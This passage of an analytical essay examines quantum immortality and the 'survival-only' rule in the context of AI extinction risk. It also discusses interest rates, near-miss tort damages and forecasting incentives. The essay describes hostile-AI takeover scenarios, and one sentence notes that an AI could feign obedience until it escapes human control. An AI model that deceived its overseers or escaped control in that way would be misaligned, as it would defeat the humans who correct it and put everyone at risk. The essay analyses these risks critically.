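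Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and ethics, argues that a world run by AI could be worth a great deal, in response to people who want to delay AI because they think extinction would destroy an enormous future. An asteroid that wiped out all complex life would leave nobody to build a civilisation, but an AI that killed humanity could build one itself. Barnett compares this to one generation replacing another. He says a utilitarian who cares equally about everyone's wellbeing has no reason to prefer future humans to future AIs merely because they are human. He suspects that the usual case for delay rests on a rarely stated preference for the human species.

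Barnett says human extinction would be a disaster for the people who died. He also accepts that utilitarians could argue for delay if AIs would lack consciousness or suffer immensely, but says few people have made that argument carefully.

The main reply was that Barnett had assumed what he needed to prove, because nobody has shown that an AI civilisation would be worth as much as a human one, and it is not even clear that AIs would matter morally. Another critic added that future people will share many of our values because they inherit our genes and culture, but AIs probably won't, so a universe that suits AIs would be worse by human standards. Barnett answered that an AI civilisation could just as well be better than ours, and that developers shape AIs by training them on data from humans.

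The average value of the AIs' world is lower if there is a substantial chance that they feel nothing, and higher if there is a chance that they would be much happier than people. Neither side had evidence precise enough to show whether *a* is above or below 30. Either way, Barnett's argument requires counting and valuing the takeover branches, so it does not support ignoring extinction. A developer who expects AI successors to flourish after humanity has gone cannot also claim that the outcome leaves no one alive.

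An immortalist who cares only about personal experience might not mind how many AIs exist, since none of them would normally be that person's successor. But Turchin thinks that if a person is bound to survive for billions of years in some branch, the most likely way is by becoming an AI or merging with one.

### One survivor or everybody

According to immortalism, each person should expect to survive, but this leaves open who else will. Suppose ten people are in danger, and a separate quantum event with even odds determines whether each of them lives. An immortalist in the group expects to live and expects four or five of the other nine to die. The branches in which all ten live have a weight of one in 1,024. If a single event determined whether the whole group lived, any survivor would find the other nine alive.

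Turchin's example of the second situation is a submerged submarine. If it were lost, everyone on board would probably die, so a crew member who survives will normally find that the others have survived too. An AI that killed all of humanity at the same instant would link people's fates in this way, but one that killed people over several months, in different places, would link them much less closely. An immortalist would then have to expect to survive while enormous numbers of other people died.

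In the most extreme case, a catastrophe leaves one person alive. Turchin points out that this would not technically be extinction, but that a lone survivor probably couldn't restart civilisation. In a separate forum exchange, a reader doubted that such a person could survive indefinitely. The reader suggested that there might be branches in which someone survives alone for a thousand years but none in which anyone survives forever, and wouldn't call that immortality.

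Torres asked whether there must be at least one timeline in which all of civilisation survives every danger and spreads into space. Turchin thinks that, if so, such timelines would outnumber those with a single survivor. This is plausible if one lucky event early on prevents the danger from arising, because that event saves everyone. But after a deadly AI has begun killing people, saving everyone might take billions of separate lucky events, while saving one person takes far fewer.

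Turchin also describes a bargain that would meet nearly all the conditions. People would offer a hostile AI a deal that gives it a 99% chance of killing everyone instantly and otherwise leaves humanity unharmed. The AI would get 99% of what it wanted, and if a quantum event made the choice, humanity would be sure to survive in some branch. If the unharmed world is worth 100, the deal is worth 1 under the standard rule. A mortalist would prefer it to certain death, but would much rather never have built the AI. Under the survival-only rule, the deal is worth 100 and is better than waiting. The deal also requires an AI that is able to kill everyone but would keep its promise to spare them if the outcome required it.

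### How the survivors would live

If only the branches with survivors count, the decision depends on what life is like in them. David Lewis argued in his Canberra lecture that people should expect to live for ever whatever bad things happen to them, as a University of Manchester page on Lewis and science fiction summarises it. Most things that can kill a person can also injure them, so somebody who keeps surviving by luck will usually collect injuries. Lewis therefore feared an endless life in a body that becomes more and more damaged.

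István Aranyosi (2012), in *Should we fear quantum torment?*, reaches a more reassuring conclusion. According to the passages that Turchin quotes, he argues that consciousness, not merely life, continues from branch to branch. On his view, the important split therefore comes just before a person would lose consciousness, whereas Lewis placed it just before death. Someone who crosses a busy road many times should expect the cars to miss rather than expect to lie for ever on the edge of death. Aranyosi adds that severe brain damage reduces the capacity to suffer, and that people who emerge from a coma do not remember it. He expects at most one extremely brief and possibly painful moment of awareness in the long run.

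Turchin objects that cancer, paralysis and depression can cause great distress while leaving a person fully conscious. This objection is stronger in the case of AI, because Aranyosi's points about brain damage don't apply to a healthy person whom an AI keeps alive against their will. His point about early escape would help if many branches avoided the catastrophe altogether. But if the design is deadly in nearly every branch, early escape would also be rare, and other unlikely ways of surviving may be more common.

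Suppose, to use invented figures, that once a deadly AI exists, people escape unharmed in one branch in a billion by weight, and the AI keeps some people captive in one in a thousand. All but about one in a million of the branches with survivors would then contain captives. Turchin calls this effect the marginalisation of measure. As ordinary ways of surviving become rarer, strange ones make up a larger share of the branches with survivors. He writes that an AI that tortures people for ever is unlikely to begin with, but could be one of the likelier ways for a human being to survive almost eternally. He concludes that immortalists should worry more than other people about suffering caused by AI.

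Turchin has also listed ways one person might outlive an AI catastrophe. The AI might malfunction and leave a few people alive. It might keep hostages for experiments or for a future bargain with aliens, and Turchin thinks some of the best outcomes are of this type, because a hostage who isn't tortured could live well. Or it might keep a great many people alive in misery. He expects a survivor to have company, because a person is more likely to be in a large group of survivors than a small one.

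Other writers imagine gentler possibilities. In *What are the surviving worlds like?*, KvmanThinking (2025) asked LessWrong readers to assume that humanity survives and describe life there. Perhaps countries had given up the race to build AI, or a lucky researcher had found a way to make it safe. One reader suggested that a nuclear war or an engineered disease had first destroyed the industry AI depends on without killing everyone, and that people used the delay to come up with something better.

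All of this is guesswork, and no one has a good way to estimate how common each kind of survival would be. But the answer strongly affects the score for building, which the earlier formula gives as 45 + 0.5*f*. If life in the freak branches is worth 50, building scores 70 and an immortalist builds. If most survivors there are captives whose lives are worth −200, building scores −55.

### An oppressive world in the example

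The survival-only rule can recommend waiting even when an AI catastrophe meets every condition. Suppose the 50% chance of annihilation is entirely quantum, death would be instant and no observers would remain. The original example changes only by replacing the fair world with an oppressive one worth −200. In that world, an AI might keep people alive in misery, or a small group might use AI to rule everyone else permanently.

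| Result of building | Share of all outcomes | Share of outcomes with survivors | Value | Contribution to survival-only value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing world | 40% | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| Oppressive world | 10% | 20% | −200 | −40 |
| Annihilation | 50% | Dropped | 0 | None |

The survival-only value of building falls from 90 to 40, so a society following the rule waits. It also waits under the standard rule, where building is worth 40 − 20 = 20. Dropping annihilation doubles the contributions of both the oppressive world and the flourishing one. Building and waiting would tie if the oppressive world were worth −100.

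With a deadlier AI, the survival-only rule can now be more pessimistic than the standard rule. Suppose that the chance of annihilation rises to 80% and the chance of a flourishing world falls to 10%, while the chance of an oppressive world stays at 10%. The standard value of building is 10 − 20 = −10. The survival-only value is −10 ÷ 0.2 = −50, because half of the branches with survivors are now oppressive. The forum commenter's expectation that survivors would look around and find everything fine would be wrong in half of those branches.

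An immortalist could answer that waiting is dangerous too. If Lewis was right, people who never build a powerful AI can expect to grow older and sicker without end, and Turchin hopes that a beneficial AI will prevent this by curing ageing. The prospect of endless decline would lower the value of waiting and could make building the better choice again. But both choices would then frighten this immortalist, who could take no comfort from the idea that only survivors count.

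If waiting is still worth 60, even a small chance of oppression makes waiting the better choice. If *t* is the probability of the oppressive world given that anyone survives, building is worth 100 − 300*t*, which is more than 60 only if *t* is below about 13%. If the probability of annihilation is 50%, society should wait when the overall chance of an oppressive world is more than about 7%. If the probability of annihilation is 99%, that threshold falls to about one in 750.

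## Investors, courts and forecasters whose payoffs end with extinction

People who reject the survival-only rule can still work under incentives that leave out extinction. Once everyone is dead, an investor collects no dividends, a developer pays no damages, and nobody checks the forecasts. Because only survivors can gain or lose money and reputation, people who respond to these incentives may act as though extinction didn't count. How strongly they do so depends on whether the incentives in effect treat extinction as a loss, as nothing or as a success.

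### Choosing between shares

Suppose two shares will be worth 200 and 150 in ten years if humanity survives, and nothing if it doesn't. If the chance of survival is *s*, their average values are 200*s* and 150*s*, so the first is better whatever *s* is. The risk of extinction cancels because it is the same for both shares, as it would in any choice between options with equal risk. An investor comparing the shares can therefore ignore extinction and still believe that it matters.

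The chance of survival, *s*, doesn't cancel if the investor could also spend the money instead of investing it. Suppose each share costs 100, which would otherwise pay for a holiday this summer. She enjoys the holiday whether or not humanity survives the decade, but the first share pays its 200 only if humanity survives. If she values money equally whenever she spends it, the share beats the holiday only when 200*s* is more than 100, so *s* must be above 50%. An investor who followed the survival-only rule would compare 200 with 100 and buy the share even at a 1% chance of survival.

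James Miller's puzzle about the digit of pi has a version for investors. In *Quantum Immortality*, he writes that a long-term investment will benefit him only if humanity survives, so the likely cause of survival affects what he should buy. Shares in a company such as Microsoft should do extremely well if AI is as powerful as pessimists expect and humanity survives by luck, but they may disappoint if the pessimists are wrong because AI stalls.

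On Miller's figures, people survive in 137 of 1,280 cases, 128 of them because AI is safe and nine through luck. If an AI share paid ten times the investor's stake in the lucky cases and returned only the stake in the safe ones, its average payout across the 137 cases would be (128 × 1 + 9 × 10) ÷ 137, or about 1.6 times the stake. A railway share that doubled the stake in all 137 would be the better investment.

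The investor can use the survivors' figures to choose between the shares, though they don't show in advance that AI is safe. This is because averaging over all 1,280 cases shrinks both returns by the same proportion, to 0.17 times the stake for the AI share and 0.21 for the railway. Both are far below 1, so an investor who believed Miller's figures would probably do better to spend the money now.

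### Why expected extinction should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that market prices should indicate whether investors expect powerful AI soon. People would have less reason to save if they expected AI to make everyone rich, because they would already have plenty later, or to kill everyone, because they would not be alive to spend their savings. Borrowers would then have to offer savers more, so either expectation should raise real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation.

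The simplest version of their argument uses a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *g* ÷ *σ*

Here, *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* measures how much people discount the future, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. If *σ* is 1 and both *ρ* and *g* are 1%, the interest rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. Extinction risk enters through *ρ*, so a 5% chance of extinction each year would raise the original 2% rate to about 7%.

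A more general formula shows where survival comes in. Let *s* now be the chance of surviving until next year, *β* a person's patience, and *u*′ the value of one more dollar of spending, which falls as people get richer:

1 = *β* × *s* × E[*u*′(next year) ÷ *u*′(this year)] × (1 + *r*)

E stands for an average over the possible futures. (Chow and colleagues describe the symbol they use for *s* as the probability of death, but it works in the equation as the chance of survival.) Suppose people are perfectly patient and expect to be as rich next year as they are now. If the chance of survival is 90%, they will be content to spend the same amount in both years, instead of more now, only if *r* is 1 ÷ 0.9 − 1, or about 11%. People who followed the survival-only rule would leave out *s* and accept 0%, however likely extinction was. Low interest rates could therefore mean either that investors think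 extinction is unlikely or that they ignore it.

Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, so fear of it should lower their price, but hope of growth might raise it. Even the effect of growth is unclear, because growth also raises interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today.

### Whether people save less when they expect to die

Chow and colleagues used forecasts from 89 countries to test the part of the theory about growth. When forecasters raised their estimate of long-run growth by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates.

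Chow and colleagues rely mainly on studies of individuals for evidence of how the prospect of death affects saving and investment. A new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives and led them to save more and invest more in education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which greatly shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Evidence about whole societies is thinner, and the Cold War correlations they report between fear of nuclear war and saving are mixed, some positive and others negative.

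A forum commenter made a good objection to treating education as a measure of saving: someone who gives up on college may put the money into something that will outlast them and benefit their family. The objection also shows why extinction might affect saving more than an ordinary illness does, since a dying parent can leave money to her children but extinction leaves no heirs. Halperin's own argument allows for bequests. In the Mercatus Center podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he says that people who expect to die have no reason to save if they don't want to leave anything behind.

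The same commenter doubted that people would borrow heavily before a possible doomsday. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that there is a 50% chance the world will end tomorrow. Bob offers Alice a million dollars today for her holiday home, worth 1.5 million, which she would hand over the day after tomorrow. If the world ends, she will be dead whether or not she took the money, and if it doesn't, she will be half a million poorer, so her average loss is $250,000. The deal seems to give her an average gain of $250,000 only if the million counts as a gain even when the world ends.

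The two answers differ over whether a million dollars is worth anything to someone who has one day to spend it. If Alice had five years, she would have more use for it. Another commenter considered a person with $5 million who had planned to spend $100,000 a year for 50 years, then learned of a 50% chance that the world would end in five years. On a common assumption about how quickly extra money loses its value, her best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that. This raises her expected satisfaction by less than 1%, so even a small cost of moving the money might deter her.

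That weakens the prediction about individuals more than the one about the economy. If everyone tried to spend 82% more at once, there would not be enough to buy, and interest rates would have to rise until people gave up. But if most people thought the gain was too small to bother, there would be little pressure on rates.

Some objections to the claim that AI would raise interest rates apply only to its effect on growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that growth might mainly take the form of new kinds of goods, and people would still have a reason to save for them. Chow and colleagues accept that rates need not rise in that case, but they think extinction risk would still raise them, because people have less reason to save for goods they may not live to buy.

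### What bond prices show

In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that powerful AI was probably decades away or that markets were badly wrong. In the podcast, recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He would expect a far higher rate if investors believed a transformation was imminent.

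AI doesn't seem to have caused the rise. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied estimates of the natural rate, the short-term real interest rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances. These estimates have risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020, but they fell by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in the days around major AI news.

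*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found a similar pattern around 30 release dates for major AI models. Yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around the 17 releases when forecasters also began to expect general AI sooner. In a simple model, the average fall means that investors lowered their estimate of either annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points.

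An "extreme outcome" here could be extinction or its opposite. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, shows that "doom" and "bliss" have the same effect on asset prices. Money has no value to the dead, and in the model it also has no value to people who already have everything they want. Bond prices alone therefore can't show whether investors expect doom or bliss.

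Andrews and Farboodi tested whether beliefs about doom or bliss were the whole explanation by comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones that pay out at the same time. Either outcome would make both kinds equally worthless, so if investors had only changed their minds about doom or bliss, the bonds' relative price would have stayed the same. It did shift for longer-term bonds, so something else must have changed too.

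The falling yields have other possible explanations. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* attributes them to better government finances, because growth from AI would make the national debt easier to repay and the bonds safer. The data can't show which explanation is right. They give no sign that investors expect extinction soon, but even a confident estimate of their expectations would not show how bad they think extinction would be.

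### Damages that nobody can collect

A profit-seeking developer has some reason to avoid extinction, because extinction would also end its profits. Suppose that, in the build-or-wait example, a company that builds would earn 100 in the flourishing world, 50 in the fair one and nothing after annihilation. Its expected profit from building is then 45, not the survival-only score of 90, because the average includes the zero profit from extinction.

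The company can still make a choice that is bad for everyone else. Waiting is worth 60 to society, but it might be worth only 20 to the company if a rival would take its customers. The company then builds, because building is worth 45 to it. Its accounts also leave out the harm to other people. If extinction has a value of −100 to society, building is worth −5 to society but still 45 to the company.

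The usual way to make a company count such harm is to let the victims sue. Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that this fails for AI, because most of the expected harm lies in catastrophes so large that nobody could be compensated. He calls these risks uninsurable. They include disasters short of extinction, since a company that killed a hundred million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid the survivors.

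Insurance alone doesn't make developers account for the risk of extinction. An insurer pays no claims after extinction, so it has no more reason to charge for the risk than the developer has to pay for it. An insurer that charged for it anyway would lose customers to one that didn't.

### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes collecting damages before an extinction, while courts still exist. When an AI system causes limited harm that could easily have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. The written introduction to the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) calls such disasters "nearly catastrophic". Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of a system that reveals its harmful aims too soon and is likely to be reprogrammed or shut down. A system that better understood its situation might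 have pretended to be obedient until it could escape human control.

In the build-or-wait example, a 50% chance of annihilation, valued at −100, is an expected harm of 50. Suppose the fair world, which has a 10% chance of occurring, is one in which a near miss has taken place. A court would have to charge damages of 500 in that world to make the company expect to pay 50. Building would then be worth 45 − 50 = −5 to the company, so it would wait.

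But the company makes only 50 in the fair world, so it could not pay 500. If it can lose only that profit, building is still worth 40, more than the 20 it gets from waiting. Near-miss damages can therefore run into the same problem as ordinary damages. They work better when the danger is smaller or near misses are more common. If the chance of annihilation were 1%, with near misses still at 10%, the necessary charge would be only 10.

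One reason to require AI developers to carry insurance is that it would increase the amount a court could collect. An insurer that had to pay for near misses would also have a reason to check a developer's safety measures before covering the developer. Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk Weil gave in February 2026 describes insurance requirements that would rise with the dangerous capabilities of a developer's models.

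The proposal depends on near misses. Weil, writing for the research institute LawAI, accepts that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warnings. A developer might also respond by training its systems to avoid the small failures that lead to lawsuits, without making those systems less likely to cause a large one. Courts would need to impose the largest damages for failures that a developer can prevent only by also making the catastrophe less likely.

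According to Weil's forum post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, current US law requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, the two main things he wants to change. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The reports could help identify near misses, but the Act creates no damages for them. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from December 2026, lets people claim for harm from defective software without proving negligence. It compensates them only for harm they have suffered, so it does not make a developer pay for a catastrophe that was narrowly avoided.

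### Forecasts that nobody can mark

Forecasters are often scored by squaring the difference between the probability they stated and what happened, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes there is a 20% chance of extinction and says so expects a penalty of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Saying zero would raise the expected penalty to 0.2, so the forecaster does better by reporting what they believe.

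After extinction, however, nobody calculates the score. The second term disappears, leaving an expected penalty of 0.032 for saying 20% and nothing for saying zero, so the forecaster does best by forecasting zero. A prediction market fails in a similar way. A ticket that pays a dollar if humanity dies out is worth nothing to anyone, so its price would be close to zero however likely people thought extinction was.

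Reputation, like a forecaster's score, matters only if someone survives. In *Quantum Immortality*, Miller imagines a status-conscious person who will support the pessimists only if posterity is likely to admire them for it. On his figures, AI is 90% likely to be dangerous, but the pessimists turn out wrong and look foolish in 93% of the cases where people survive, so this person would keep quiet about a danger they thought very likely.

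One remedy is "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of careful forecasters will say. If each group expects the other to look for the truth, its best guess about the other's answer is its own estimate of the truth. The economist Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed the method in 2021, and the Forecasting Research Institute used it in a 2022 tournament on existential risks. The median forecaster with a record of accuracy put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

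Scoring forecasters on how closely they predict another group's forecast gives them a reason to think about the question, but it can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. A forecaster who privately puts the probability of extinction at 20% but expects the other group to say 1% does best by saying 1%. The scores would then show close agreement even if the answer was wrong.

Another remedy is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. If the timing of the payments makes no difference to Yudkowsky, the bet favours him when the chance of extinction is above 50%, because he then expects to repay less than he received. Caplan has to trust him to keep enough money to repay.

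The bet is equivalent to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who could borrow at Halperin's 2.75% would owe only $142 after 13 years, and would not have to repay it after extinction either. A pessimist who can borrow cheaply can therefore bet on extinction without finding an optimist. If enough people did this, interest rates would rise, as Chow and colleagues predict. But the money helps only someone who wants to spend it before extinction, which was Alice's difficulty too.

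### No incentive and no reason

AI developers work under several of these arrangements at once. Success would make them rich, while extinction would leave nobody to sue them or blame them for ignoring warnings. Their public position, however, has been that extinction counts. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, which Chow and colleagues quote, calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Someone who believed that only outcomes with survivors count would have no reason to make it a priority.

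In the Mercatus Center interview in 2026, Halperin described friends in San Francisco who expect AI to soon bring either untold prosperity or the death of everyone. He observed that people there are investing tens of billions of dollars based on beliefs like these. His account of these views does not include the claim that deaths with no survivors are irrelevant. People who fear extinction may build AI because they think a more careless rival would otherwise build it, or because, like someone applying Bostrom's formula, they think the possible benefits justify the risk. People who build AI for either reason still count extinction as a loss, though their reason could be a bad one.

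A person can have a reason to count a harm without having an incentive to do so. A factory owner who will never be caught poisoning a river faces no penalty, but the harm to people downstream is still a reason to stop. If the owner doesn't care about them, a fine may work where argument has failed. The survival-only rule is a claim about reasons. It holds that extinction gives a developer no reason for caution, even when the developer has no incentive to ignore it.

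Near-miss damages could influence even a developer who believed this, because they would be due in a world with survivors. In the example, damages of 500 in the fair world would turn the company's gain of 50 there into a loss of 450. If the company could pay, its survival-only score for building would fall from 90 to (40 − 45) ÷ 0.5 = −10, and it would wait. A bet paid in advance would not influence such a developer. Someone who counted only futures with survivors would see Caplan's offer as a promise to pay $200 for $100, and would turn it down however likely they thought extinction was.
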